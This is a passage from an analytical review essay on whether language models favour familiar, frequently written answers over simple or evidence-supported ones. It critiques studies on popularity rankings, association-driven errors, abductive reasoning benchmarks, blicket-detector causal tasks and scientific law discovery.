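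Common numbers are often small or round, which makes them easier to multiply, so these gaps may partly reflect simplicity. But GPT-J did over 20 points better when multiplying by 24 than by 23, even though those numbers are almost the same size.

In *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026) used OLMo, a family of models with published training text. They searched 7.4 trillion tokens for 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products, including their alternative names. From a larger sample of each type, they chose the 200 entities that appeared most often and the 200 that appeared least often. They then asked two OLMo models which entity in each pair was more popular, and combined the answers into a ranking.

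The table shows how closely the models' rankings and Wikipedia page views matched the counts in the training text. A correlation of 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. Each figure is an average over the five types.

| Ranking compared with training-text counts | All entities | Least frequent | Most frequent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.755 | 0.101 | 0.408 |
| OLMo with 7 billion parameters | 0.737 | 0.283 | 0.450 |
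| OLMo with 32 billion parameters | 0.795 | 0.308 | 0.509 |

Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgements follow training exposure more closely than Wikipedia popularity. Their published correlations support only part of this, because they all involve the training-text counts. The correlation between the judgements and Wikipedia page views is also needed to show that exposure predicts the judgements better than page views do. Across all entities, the smaller model's ranking correlated slightly less strongly with the counts than the page views did.

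The results for rare entities are more suggestive, because the models' rankings still had some relation to the counts even though page views had almost none. Relying on exposure isn't obviously a mistake in this task, though, since how much people write about something is part of its popularity.

### When an association outweighs the prompt

Suppose someone wants to wash their car at a car wash 50 metres away and asks whether to walk or drive. Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026) report in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* that many models recommend walking. They propose that the short distance triggers a common association with walking, which outweighs the less common association between a car wash and needing the car there.

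In their account, a model implicitly picks out a cue in the prompt, k, and a task associated with that cue, t. The prior probability of each pair, π(k, t), is the share of cues in the training text that are k, multiplied by the share of those that occur with t. Under certain assumptions, the odds of the wrong answer are then at least approximately:

P(wrong | prompt) / P(right | prompt) ≳ [π(k_s, t_s) / π(k\*, t\*)] × [P(wrong | prompt, k_s, t_s) / P(right | prompt, k\*, t\*)]

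The subscript s marks the shortcut and the star marks the correct route. The last fraction compares how strongly each route leads to its own answer.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that short distances make up 4% of the cues in the training text, and 90% of them occur with choosing how to travel based on distance. The prior for this pair is 0.036. If car washes make up 0.2% of the cues, and 90% of them occur with bringing a car, the prior for that pair is 0.0018. If both routes give their answers the same probability, the odds favor walking 20 to 1, a probability of about 95%.

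So far, the example gives the prompt no influence over which route the model takes. The theorem also assumes this, and its result depends mostly on that assumption, because the more frequent association must win when the prompt provides no evidence. Hu and colleagues extend the argument to prompts that provide limited evidence. If the wording of the question favours the car-wash route by five to one, the odds for walking fall to four to one, a probability of 80%. If it favours that route by 100 to one, driving is ahead by five to one. The account therefore explains how frequency could outweigh a prompt, but whether it does depends on how strongly the model responds to the prompt.

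The researchers tested four families of models on 500 everyday questions of this kind. In one, an inspector is waiting to test a trailer's brakes, and the user asks whether to bring the trailer or walk over without it. Error rates were 4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 9% for GPT-5.2, 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 36% for DeepSeek V3.2.

Another test had 2,925 questions, each with a description that fitted two similar scientists except for one fact that ruled out one of them. Given only the scientists' names and the description, models chose the wrong scientist between 2.5% and 37% of the time, depending on the model and how much it reasoned. When the prompt included both scientists' profiles, no model was wrong more than 3.4% of the time.

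The models made many of these errors despite knowing the relevant facts. The researchers asked separately whether the deciding fact applied to each scientist. With little reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered both questions correctly for 76% of the items, but still chose the wrong scientist in 19% of those cases. More reasoning reduced its overall error rate from 24% to 6%. GPT-5.2's error rate fell only from 12% to 10%, and Gemini's rose slightly, from 2.5% to 3.2%. Comparisons between Gemini and the other models are less reliable because Gemini helped write the questions.

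The models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous one, whereas a simple preference for famous names should have led to more. With more reasoning, GPT-5.2 was wrong 8% of the time in those cases and 14% of the time in the others. Hu and colleagues suggest that the errors come from more specific associations, such as between a scientist and an award. They could not count these associations, which are central to their theory, in the models' training text.

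### Diseases in text and in the population

Surveys measure how common many medical conditions are, so models' answers can be compared with real rates. Depression and anxiety disorders, for example, are about 1.5 to 2 times as common in women as in men. If models assigned a sex to patients in these proportions, 60% to 67% would be women. *Evaluating the Presence of Sex Bias in Clinical Reasoning* (2026) reports that models assigned such cases to women almost every time, even when the researchers repeated the question.

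The models may still have had the right base rates, because a model that must give one answer should choose the likelier sex every time. Their stated probabilities would help show whether they exaggerate the difference between the sexes or only choose the likelier one.

*Plausible Patients, Impossible Populations* (2026) avoids this difficulty by using numerical answers. It had four models simulate people filling in a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. Across 28,800 responses, the average for every demographic group was 2.8 to 5.5 points higher than in a national survey of Americans. Reporting bias may be one reason, since people who feel fine seldom write about not being depressed. But the study didn't compare the models' answers with their training text, and a request to simulate a patient may itself suggest illness.

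Tracing such errors to text also requires counts from the text. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) describes a method that measures how strongly race and gender are associated with particular diseases in datasets commonly used in training, then compares those associations with GPT-4's answers and with actual prevalence in the United States.

Rare diseases show how hard it can be to separate the effect of prevalence from the effect of how much has been written. In *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), models scored 0.159 higher (on a scale from 0 to 1) on less rare diseases than on extremely rare ones. Doctors also publish more about the less rare diseases, so the models may have been trained on more text about them. The researchers therefore compared diseases with the same number of cases in their collection, and the gap shrank only slightly, to 0.151. When they instead matched each less rare disease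 with the extremely rare one closest to it in number of cases, the gap was 0.169.

This is some evidence that text frequency isn't the whole explanation. But the number of collected cases is only a rough guide to what was in the models' training data, and the researchers don't claim to have separated the two.

### When frequency is a good guide

Favoring frequent answers is reasonable when frequency in text reflects the facts, and one could argue that it usually does. Frequency in OLMo's training text has a correlation of 0.755 with Wikipedia page views, which suggests that it reflects popularity. As Lehmann and colleagues point out, Mount Everest is famous because it is the tallest mountain, so choosing the famous mountain will often give the right answer.

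The cipher errors also look more reasonable from this point of view. Most messages that people encode are ordinary sentences, so a model that can't quite decode a word usually does better by choosing the more likely one. McCoy and colleagues chose tasks and sentences to make this policy fail. Their results show that models are sensitive to probability, but don't measure how often this causes errors in ordinary use.

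This defence works only when the model lacks better information. Suppose that the more famous river is the longer one 70% of the time, and that the model's own length figures independently identify the longer river 90% of the time. When the two disagree, the figures will be right about 79% of the time, so the model should follow them. If the figures were right only 60% of the time overall, they would be right in just 39% of disagreements, and the model should choose the more famous river.

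The larger models that Lehmann and colleagues tested behaved somewhat like this. They tended to rely on their own figures when those were accurate and far apart, and on popularity and the other cues when the figures were less reliable. The smallest models made little distinction between these cases and often relied on the cues even when their own figures would have given the right answer.

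## Explaining observations in invented worlds

The tests in the previous section used real ciphers, rivers and diseases, which people write about at very different rates. Researchers can remove those differences by inventing the subject. Dalpists, for example, are invented, so a model that concludes that they are rainy can't be repeating a popular belief about them.

In *Do Language Models Follow Occam's Razor?*, Sun and Saparov (2025) used this idea to build InAbHyD, a benchmark of over 2,000 problems. Its name refers to induction, which infers a general rule from individual cases, and abduction, which reasons from observations to a hypothesis that would explain them. A revised version of the paper adds results for GPT-5.4 and o3, two OpenAI reasoning models.

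Each problem describes a tree of invented categories. In one problem, rompuses, sarpers and gergits are kinds of dalpist. Amy is a rompus, Pamela is a sarper and Jerry is a dalpist. All three are rainy, and the model has to explain why. The intended answer is that all dalpists are rainy.

A program writes each problem by building a complete tree, hiding one or more facts, and generating, for each hidden fact, about three observations it would explain. A hidden fact can give a category a property (as here), place a person in a category, or place one category inside another. GPT-4o then rewrites the problem in more natural English, though this rewriting made little difference to the results.

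### Scoring an explanation

Sun and Saparov score each answer in three ways. Weak accuracy is the share of answers that explain every observation. Strong accuracy is the share that match the hidden facts exactly, since the hidden facts are meant to be the simplest explanation. The third score, quality, measures how much work each hypothesis does:

quality = (average uses per hypothesis in the answer) / (average uses per hidden fact)

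A hypothesis counts as used each time it serves as a step in explaining an observation. An answer that leaves any observation unexplained has a quality of zero.

The paper illustrates this with real animals. The hidden facts are that Fae is a tiger, all mammals are hairy and all rodents are mammals. Each is used three times, which makes nine uses. Suppose a model instead gives five hypotheses:

| Hypothesis | Uses |
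|---|---|
| Fae is a tiger | 3 |
| All mammals are hairy | 3 |
| All rats are mammals | 2 |
| All squirrels are mammals | 1 |
| All cats are hairy | 1 |

The answer has ten uses, so its quality is (10/5)/(9/3), or 0.67. It loses marks because it splits the rule about rodents in two and adds a rule about cats that the rule about mammals already covers. An answer that only repeats the observations scores lower. In "Amy is rainy, Pamela is rainy and Jerry is rainy", each of the three statements is used once, while the hidden fact about dalpists is used three times, so the quality is 0.33.

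So simplicity here means explaining the observations with few, widely used hypotheses. To check the score against human judgement, Sun and Saparov asked three people with graduate degrees to choose the best of three candidate answers to each of 100 problems. The score matched the majority choice 79% of the time, compared with 51% for a rule based on length. But Sun and Saparov had told them to prefer concise answers, so the result doesn't show that they would have done so anyway.

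### Valid answers and simplest answers

With one hidden fact and a tree of height one, the models scored above 80% on both weak and strong accuracy. Taller trees were harder, more so for some kinds of fact than others. At height four, Gemma 3 27B explained all the observations nearly 50% of the time when the hidden fact was a person's category, but only about 10% of the time when it was a link between two categories. Sun and Saparov suggest that a model can find a person's category by searching for one with the right property, without understanding the rest of the tree.

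Problems with several hidden facts were harder still. Between heights one and two, accuracy fell from above 80% to below 50% for every model except GPT-4o, although the average number of hidden facts rose only from 3.0 to 3.5. Extra facts lower accuracy because an answer must get every fact right, but this explains little of the drop. A model that found each fact independently 93% of the time would solve 80% of problems with three facts and about 78% with 3.5.

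At height four, an average problem had 47 stated facts, 20 observations and 6.6 hidden facts. Every model still explained all the observations at least 20% of the time, but strong accuracy and quality were extremely low. Quality was low partly because answers that left something unexplained count as zero. The average quality of the valid answers alone would be more informative.

GPT-5.4 and o3 consistently outperformed Llama 3 70B, a model from 2024. In many tests on the shorter trees, they explained all the observations almost every time, but they matched the hidden facts noticeably less often, and their strong accuracy fell faster as the trees grew. This gap is the paper's best evidence that models stray from the simplest explanation, because these two models could clearly reason about the shorter trees.

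Giving models eight solved examples improved strong accuracy and quality on trees of height three and four, but only if the examples had trees of the same height. Examples with one hidden fact and a tree of height one didn't help much. Prompting the model to set out the known links between categories before proposing hypotheses also raised scores, and weak accuracy rose the most. Further training on the benchmark's problems raised the strong accuracy of a small model, Qwen3-4B, by 11 points at height one but by only 1.5 points at height four.

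Sun and Saparov then had GPT-4o sort the models' mistakes into four types. Unnecessary hypotheses were the most common at every height. The other types were reversing a link between categories, repeating an observation as if it explained itself, and mentioning people or categories that weren't in the problem. Models had usually taken these names from the solved examples.

### What the extra hypotheses mean

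Sun and Saparov conclude that current models can't match human parsimony. But the people in their study only chose between answers they were given, so we don't know how often a person would find the simplest explanation of 20 observations about 47 facts.

An unnecessary hypothesis also doesn't always make a theory more complicated. In one of the paper's examples, dropants are a kind of gomper, and the hidden fact is that every gomper is rainy. A model's answer included both "every gomper is rainy" and "every dropant is rainy". The second statement follows from the first, so adding it assumes nothing more about the world and leaves the answer exactly as likely to be true. The answer would still fail the strong accuracy test, and its quality would be 0.83 if it contained only those two statements. The paper's sample prompts include an instruction to give hypotheses that explain all the observations,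 but not to give as few as possible.

Many of the other errors look like a failure to keep track of the tree. "All rompuses are dalpists" is no more complicated than "all dalpists are rompuses", but it's wrong if the link runs the other way. A model that gives separate rules for rats and squirrels may have overlooked that both are rodents. A preference for complicated theories also wouldn't explain why weak accuracy falls on taller trees, since a complicated theory can still explain the observations. Setting out the links between categories first helped, as we would expect if models were losing track of them.

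A more direct test would give a model two valid answers and ask which is the better explanation. If the model reliably chose the one with fewer hypotheses but rarely produced such answers itself, it would have trouble finding simple explanations rather than a preference for complicated ones.

### Why a general law can be less probable

There can also be good reasons to avoid the intended answer. The general law "All dalpists are rainy" applies to gergits, although nobody in the problem is known to be one, while the list "Amy, Pamela and Jerry are rainy" does not. Together with the stated facts, the law implies that all three people are rainy, so it can't be more probable than the list. Karl Popper raised this objection using circles and ellipses.

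Sun and Saparov defend their quality score with a Bayesian argument. Both explanations make the observations certain, so their likelihoods are equal and the choice depends on their prior probabilities. Sun and Saparov assume that theories with fewer assumptions have higher priors, and they call this premise mild. But a shorter theory can't have a higher prior than a longer one it implies, and the law about dalpists implies the list.

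One way around this is to treat the explanations as mutually exclusive. Either a law makes every dalpist rainy, or there is no law and these three happen to be rainy. Suppose the law has a prior probability of 5%, and without it each dalpist has an even chance of being rainy. Three rainy dalpists would raise the law's probability to about 30%, and six to 77%. The problems have about three observations for each hidden fact, so whether the law is more likely than not depends heavily on the prior. An invented world gives the model little basis for choosing that prior.

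People may want the law anyway because, unlike the list, it predicts whether the next dalpist will be rainy. This makes the law more useful but no more probable. A model that gives the cautious list may misunderstand the question's purpose, but it hasn't necessarily misjudged the evidence.

The benchmark contains no familiar theories, so it can't show whether a model would give up a simple explanation for one that appears often in its training text. Another set of experiments comes closer to testing this. These experiments also use unfamiliar objects, but one of the possible rules is probably much more familiar than the other.

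### A machine with two possible rules

Psychologists who study how children learn about causes often use a "blicket detector", a machine that lights up when someone puts certain objects, called blickets, on it. Under an OR rule, any one blicket is enough, while under an AND rule, all the blickets must be on the machine together. Both patterns are common in everyday life. An intruder or the wind can set off a burglar alarm, while a heart attack might require both high cholesterol and a genetic susceptibility.

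In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases* (2025), GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues turned this into a text game for language models. Each game had four or eight objects, two of which were blickets. The model had up to 32 steps. At each step, it could put one object on the machine or take one off, and it saw whether the light was on. It then had to say whether each object was a blicket.

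Any set of objects could be the blickets and either rule could apply, so there were 32 possible hypotheses for four objects and 512 for eight. A program that always made the most informative move found the blickets every time and needed a similar number of moves for both rules. The language models, which included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, did systematically worse with the AND rule. They also did worse with eight objects than with four.

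*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on the four-object version and compared them with 102 adults, half assigned to each rule. The table shows how often each model and the adults identified both the blickets and the rule.

| | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96% | 63% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79% | 42% |
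| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |
| DeepSeek's chat model | 46% | 4% |
| Adults | 94% | 67% |

Each percentage for a model comes from only 24 trials, which repeated the same six pairs of blickets four times. GPT-5's two errors with the AND rule could easily be chance, but the gaps for most of the other models are too large to be chance. The bias may therefore be disappearing in stronger models, at least when there are only four objects. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the newest models may show even less bias.

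### Choosing tests and interpreting them

A model could do badly with the AND rule because it expects one object to be enough, or because it chooses uninformative tests. Suppose two of four objects are blickets and someone tries each object alone. With an OR rule, each blicket lights up the machine, so four tests solve the puzzle. With an AND rule, nothing happens, and finding the right pair could take up to six more tests.

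Another strategy is to start with all four objects on the machine, then remove each in turn and put it back. With an AND rule, the light goes off whenever a blicket is missing, which solves the puzzle in five tests. With an OR rule, the light stays on because one blicket is always left. So neither rule is harder in itself, but testing each object alone suits the OR rule, and is a natural choice for someone who expects a single object to turn on the light.

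A related experiment suggests that models do tend to choose tests that fit what they already believe. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave models three numbers that followed a hidden rule and let them propose other triples to work out the rule. The models often proposed triples that fitted their current guess, which rarely shows that a guess is too narrow. Prompting them to look for counterexamples raised the average success rate from 42% to 56%. Models trained to look for counterexamples without being prompted also did better on the blicket task.

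To separate the choice of tests from their interpretation, GX-Chen and colleagues gave the models results from tests that the optimal program had chosen. These results left only one possible answer. When the rule was AND, all the models did better with these results than with those from GPT-4o's own tests, so poor choice of tests was part of the problem. Only DeepSeek-R1 became almost perfect, and GPT-4o still did worse with the AND rule than with the OR rule. For the other models, either the expectation of a single cause overrode the evidence, or the results were harder to interpret when the rule was AND.

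### Adults, children and ambiguous evidence

GX-Chen and colleagues also repeated an experiment that psychologists had used to compare adults with children. In one version, a participant first sees a machine that lights up for one particular pair of objects but not for any single object. The participant then sees three new objects, A, B and C, tested on the same machine. Neither A nor B lights it up alone, but A and C together do. Nobody tries C alone.

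If the machine still needs a combination, A and C are both blickets. If one object is now enough, only C is. The participant's answer to whether A is a blicket therefore shows which rule they believe. Gopnik, O'Grady and colleagues (2017), in *Changes in cognitive flexibility and hypothesis search across human life history*, report the share of each age group that said yes:

| Age | Said that A was a blicket |
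|---|---|
| 4 | 92% |
| 6 to 7 | 56% |
| 9 to 11 | 60% |
| 12 to 14 | 28% |
| Adults | 25% |

Most of the language models answered more like the adults than like the four-year-olds. These models favoured the OR rule even after seeing evidence that this machine followed an AND rule.

The adults might have thought that "blicket" meant an object that works alone. To check this, Gopnik and colleagues also asked participants to switch on the machine. Adults and adolescents were more likely than younger children to try single objects, so they seem to have believed in the OR rule and not just used the word differently. GX-Chen and colleagues wrote three versions of the instructions for the main game. One version defined a blicket as an object whose position is statistically related to the machine's state. The models still did worse with the AND rule when the researchers took each model's best result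 across all the instructions and prompting methods.

Adults do better when they run their own tests. Samiei and colleagues paired each adult who explored the machine with another who only watched the same tests and results. With the AND rule, 69% of those who explored identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched. A third group proposed tests of their own but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% of them were right. So how persuasive adults find the same evidence can depend on whether it answers a question they have just asked.

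### Sampling and eliminating hypotheses

GX-Chen and colleagues interpret the bias as a prior that gives too much weight to OR rules. They tried to replace it with a more even prior by asking the model to write many different hypotheses as short computer programs, such as one that returns "on" if objects 0 and 7 are both on the machine. They discarded duplicates and gave the rest equal weight. The model then had to choose actions that would eliminate as many hypotheses as possible, and running the programs showed which hypotheses still fitted the results.

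They tried this with eight objects and 16 to 96 initial hypotheses. With more hypotheses, the model chose better tests and gave better answers, and the difference between the two rules disappeared.

This fits the view that the bias comes from the prior, because equal weights remove any advantage for OR rules among the hypotheses on the list. But the method also tracks which hypotheses the evidence has ruled out, which the model previously had to do itself. A useful comparison would keep the list and the automatic checking but weight the hypotheses by how often the model proposed them. If the bias returned, the prior would be the likelier cause.

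The method also needs the right hypothesis to be on the list. That is easy here because eight objects form only 28 pairs, and applying both rules to each pair gives 56 hypotheses. It would be harder for most scientific questions, which have more possible answers.

### Whether the OR rule is simpler or more familiar

GX-Chen and colleagues describe OR rules as "simpler" in one passage and as "common, intuitive" in another. If OR rules are simpler, the models' bias toward them is a preference for simple explanations, though a mistaken one when the evidence supports the AND rule. If they are only more familiar, the bias is closer to the preference for frequent answers.

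The two rules are equally simple by several measures. "A or B" and "A and B" both have two causes and one logical operator. They also have the same sensitivity, the measure from the experiments on Boolean functions, since on average one of the two inputs would change the output if flipped alone. Each rule also becomes the other if we describe when the light is off and which objects are missing. "The light comes on when both blickets are present" means the same as "the light goes off when either blicket is missing", which is an OR rule about missing objects.

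The OR rule is simpler if we count the causes needed to light the machine once, because one blicket is enough. Counting causes this way resembles the human preference for a single disease that explains all of a patient's symptoms. In the test with objects A, B and C, it favours the answer that only C is a blicket.

But counting the machine's rules gives the opposite result. The participant has seen that this machine needed a pair of objects. One AND rule covers both sets of objects, but if only C is a blicket, the machine must have changed its rule or must work differently for some objects. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes the belief that a machine responds to combinations as more abstract than any belief about which objects are blickets. A learner who looked for simplicity at that level would choose the AND rule, as most four-year-olds did.

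The age differences fit familiarity better. Gopnik and colleagues describe older learners as preferring a familiar hypothesis even when it fits the evidence less well, and adults have spent many more years using switches and buttons that work singly. According to *Childhood as a solution to explore–exploit tensions*, children also start out thinking that combinations are less likely, but they accept combinations more readily than adults do when the evidence supports them. Experience may not fully explain the age differences, though. In a similar experiment about why people take risks, 12- to 14-year-olds were more willing than six-year-olds to accept an unfamiliar explanation, despite having had more time to form habits.

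Language models learn from text where people learn from experience. GX-Chen and colleagues suggest that models may have picked up the bias from human writing, but present this as speculation and call for further work to test it. Reporting bias could make AND rules look rarer in training text than they are in the world. For example, people say that a match started a fire without mentioning the oxygen.

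To help test whether the rule's logical form matters, researchers could describe the machine in reverse, starting with every object on it and asking which ones turn the light off when removed. If models did much better with the AND rule described this way, its logical complexity couldn't have been the problem, because the rule would be the same. Models could still be favouring single causes, either because these are simpler or because they are more familiar.

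To separate those two possibilities, researchers would have to control the training data, as Deora and colleagues did with Markov chains. They could train small models on descriptions of many machines and vary the share that follow an AND rule. If the models favoured whichever rule was more common, familiarity would explain the bias. Favouring the OR rule even when most machines followed an AND rule would be evidence of a built-in preference for single causes.

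## Judging scientific theories with and without their names

Real scientific theories, unlike dalpists and blickets, have a history. In 1904, the physicist Hendrik Lorentz held that light travels through an invisible medium called the aether, and that moving objects change in exactly the way needed to hide their motion through it. A year later, Albert Einstein obtained the same predictions without the aether. Both theories fit the measurements, but Einstein's is simpler if one counts the things each theory assumes that no measurement could reveal. A language model could prefer Einstein's theory for that reason, or because much of its training text treats him as right.

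One way to test whether a model prefers simple explanations or frequently written ones is to hide the theories' names. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), researchers tested whether an OpenAI model with 20 billion parameters could identify the "reinterpretation" in pairs of rival theories. They define this as a theory that treats part of the old description as unobservable and either gives it a new meaning or drops it, as Einstein did with the aether. Three pairs came from history, and the researchers constructed two more.

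The model saw each pair of theories 12 times in each of three versions. The first version kept the theories' names. The second replaced the names with arbitrary ones but kept the statistics on how well each theory fitted the data. The third also used arbitrary names but left out the statistics. Guessing would score 50%.

| Pair of theories | Names shown | Names replaced | Names replaced, no statistics |
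|---|---|---|---|
| Relativity or Lorentz's aether | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Quasicrystals or twinned crystals | 100% | 50% | 42% |
| Dark energy or grey dust | 67% | 42% | 50% |
| Two constructed pairs | 83% | 25% | 38% |
| All 60 trials | 87% | 48% | 53% |

The crystal dispute began in 1984, when Dan Shechtman and colleagues reported an alloy with a symmetry that ordinary crystals can't have. Linus Pauling argued that the alloy was just ordinary crystals grown together. The other dispute is over why distant exploding stars looked dimmer than astronomers expected. Either the universe's expansion is speeding up or dust dims their light.

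Without the names, the model did no better overall than guessing, and the statistics made no difference. Relativity was the exception, probably because its equations contain the factor (1 − v²)^(−1/2), which is recognisable whatever letters are used. The researchers conclude that on these episodes the model behaves as though it were recalling answers instead of judging theories.

This is very little evidence. It comes from one fairly small model, and asking the same question 12 times shows how consistently the model answers it, not how well it would answer others. If we count each of the five pairs as one observation, accuracy would fall on all five by chance about one time in 32, and it didn't fall on relativity. The test also doesn't isolate simplicity. For the exploding stars, the right answer adds an unknown form of energy to the universe, while its rival needs only an unusual kind of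 dust.

### What the names add

Recall does not easily explain the results on the constructed pairs. These pairs have no history for the model to remember, yet its accuracy on them fell from 83% to 25% when the researchers replaced the names. The names must have helped in some other way, most likely by conveying what the terms mean.

Scientists need that meaning too. If someone replaced "dust", "brightness" and "distance" with P, Q and R, an astronomer judging whether dust could be the explanation could no longer use the fact that ordinary dust reddens the light passing through it. The researchers argue that missing information isn't the problem, because supplying the fit statistics didn't help. But those statistics are only one kind of information. Asking physicists to judge the renamed pairs would show how well anyone can judge them without the other kinds.

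When a model judges theories correctly with their names shown, it may be repeating scientists' verdict or following the arguments behind it, as with dark matter. Following such arguments is much of what a physics student does. The verdict is also evidence, since scientists usually settle on a theory after testing it. But a new theory has no verdict yet, so a model that relied on verdicts couldn't help judge it.

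Researchers could describe each theory in plain words that keep the meaning of every quantity without revealing which historical episode it comes from. *PhysGym* (Chen, Piękos and colleagues, 2025) uses simulated physics experiments for a similar purpose and lets researchers control how much prior knowledge the model receives. Researchers could also swap the labels, so that Einstein's name goes with the aether. The model would be relying on recall if it chose by name, and doing at least some of the judging itself if it chose by content.

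### Changing the law but keeping the names

Researchers can also keep the context and change the answer. Under Newton's law of gravity, F = Gm₁m₂/r², the force between two masses falls with the square of their distance. *NewtonBench* (Zheng, Tam and colleagues, 2025) tested models in simulated worlds with altered laws, such as F = G′m₁m₂/r^1.5.

These two formulas are equally long, with the same number of variables and operations, but Newton's is far more common in text. Measurements can distinguish them, because doubling the distance cuts the force to 25% of its previous value under Newton's law and to about 35% under the altered one. If a model measures a drop to 35% and still answers r², its prior has overridden the evidence.

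Zheng and colleagues altered 12 laws to make 108 new ones. They presented each new law alone and within two larger systems of known equations, which made 324 tasks. A model could run up to ten rounds of experiments, with up to 20 settings in each. Its answer counted as correct if the formula matched the hidden law, even if the constants had different values. The table shows part of the results.

| | Slightly altered law, alone | Heavily altered law, alone | Heavily altered law in a complex system |
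|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 90% | 88% | 40% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | 69% | 17% |
| o4-mini | 89% | 53% | 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 17% | 1% | 1% |

Remembering the textbook laws evidently did little to stop GPT-5 from finding altered ones. Its accuracy fell most when the same laws were part of a complex system, which makes measurements harder to interpret but doesn't make the law less familiar.

The other models did worse as the laws moved further from the textbook versions, but this may be because the laws also became more complicated. The researchers required each alteration to increase a formula's overall complexity, so the less familiar laws are mostly also less simple. A few altered laws do look shorter than the originals, including one in which gravity depends on only one of the two masses. If models found these shorter laws no more easily than longer ones, unfamiliarity would be the more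 likely obstacle. The main results also leave out scores for the unaltered laws, which would show how much familiarity helps.

Shojaee, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) controlled for complexity more directly in *LLM-SRBench*. They took 100 physics equations associated with Richard Feynman's lectures and solved them for different quantities. In the same way, one could rewrite the formula for kinetic energy, E = ½mv², as v = √(2E/m), the same law in a form people write less often. They measured complexity by counting the variables, constants and operations in each formula. At the same level of complexity, models found the rewritten equations substantially less often than the originals.

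That comparison probably exaggerates the effect of familiarity. The researchers removed rewritten equations that a model could produce without seeing any data, but the originals included many such equations. The best system found 31.5% of the rewritten equations, but it used GPT-4o mini, so that score is well out of date.

### Choosing a law and finding one

A model might fail to give an altered law because it favors the familiar one or because it can't work out a replacement. *SciGame* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) helps to distinguish these explanations. It paired each of 20 historical laws with an altered version and gave models four observations generated by one of the two. In one task, the model saw both formulas and had to work out which one had generated the observations. In the other, it had to find the formula itself. Success required the exact formula as well as accurate predictions.

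| | Chose correctly, familiar law true | Chose correctly, altered law true | Found the familiar law | Found the altered law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 82% | 88% | 67% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98% | 97% | 65% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 95% | 95% | 63% | 0% |
| DeepSeek-V4 Flash | 92% | 48% | 53% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 90% | 40% | 55% | 0% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 82% | 38% | 48% | 0% |

When shown both formulas, the three strongest models did about equally well whichever law was true. The other three succeeded about twice as often when the familiar law was true. The researchers had confirmed that each law fails on data from its counterpart, so these three models may have chosen the familiar law even when the data contradicted it. The altered formulas may also have been harder to check, since many contain extra terms or operations.

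None of the models found an altered historical law in 60 attempts with four observations. A plausible reason is that four observations can rule out the familiar law without identifying its replacement. A formula with four adjustable constants can usually be made to fit four observations, so many altered formulas would fit. The familiar law is much easier to find because the model has already learned it and only has to check it. A bias toward the familiar law is unlikely to explain the strongest models' failures, because they readily rejected that law when shown the alternative.

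Zhao and colleagues also used 24 laws from papers published between April and September 2026, which the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The models were given the scientific context for these laws but probably could not recall the answers. GPT-6 Astra found 21% of these laws exactly from four observations, compared with 67% of the historical laws. Recall may explain the difference, but recent research may also involve more complicated formulas. The model's predictions were much better than its formulas, with an average score of 0.91 out of 1, or 0.998 when it chose its own experiments.

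A model can predict well without finding the law because a flexible formula can give nearly the same predictions as a short one. Zhao and colleagues report that strong models tend to fit polynomials instead of looking for a formula with a physical basis. *DiscoverPhysics* (2026) describes a similar contrast in simulated worlds with strange physics. GPT-5.5 soon predicted very accurately with flexible equations, while Claude Opus 4.7 gave better explanations of the strangest worlds. So a model that gives up a familiar law doesn't necessarily replace it with a simple one.

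### Measuring how familiar each formula is

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, measured how well models could recall each of 118 published formulas, rather than dividing laws into familiar and altered ones as the comparisons so far do. They described the variables, showed no data and asked each model for the formula five times. They counted a formula as recalled if at least three of the model's answers matched it. All 14 models recalled the same 11 formulas, and no model recalled any of another 46. This measures recall directly, but it's only a rough guide to how often a formula appears in training text.

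The models then experimented on simulators whose hidden laws were published formulas with something added. In one, the researchers added a term for the energy that earthquake waves lose as they travel. When every model knew the published formula, the models recovered at least the published part of the law 92% of the time, compared with 61% when none did. But they recovered the complete law only 12% to 13% of the time, however well known its published part was.

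In a task based on the Beer–Lambert law, which describes how materials absorb light, all 14 models found the published formula and none found the complete law. This could reflect a preference for either simplicity or frequency, because the published formula is both shorter and more familiar. Stopping at that formula could also sometimes be reasonable, because the simulated measurements are noisy and limited in number, so the data may not always justify an extra term.

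The models recovered no fewer complete laws when they knew the published formula well, which suggests that familiarity was not the main obstacle. Recovery varied much more between models than with familiarity. GPT-6 recovered 42% of the complete laws overall and 39% of those built on formulas that no model knew, while GPT-4o mini recovered none.

In a separate test with real data, the models tried to improve on the published formulas. They succeeded 36% of the time when no model knew the formula and 12% when all of them did. Knowing a formula may have discouraged them from looking further, but the best-known formulas may also be the hardest to improve.

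### Models trained on old books

A model can't have learned which theory won if all its training text was written before the dispute was settled. The shift from Earth-centred to Sun-centred astronomy would be a good case for testing such a model. Copernicus's predictions were about as accurate as Ptolemy's, so accuracy alone didn't decide between them. But Copernicus had the simpler explanation of why planets sometimes seem to move backwards, because the Earth's motion accounts for it in every planet.

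For *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, De Bernardis (2026) trained a 110-million-parameter model on 2,851 documents from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. These included fairly modern literature and history, but De Bernardis filtered out astronomy and references to the Earth's motion as far as possible. A second training stage used a mixture that was 80% pre-Copernican astronomy, including works by Ptolemy and Aristotle.

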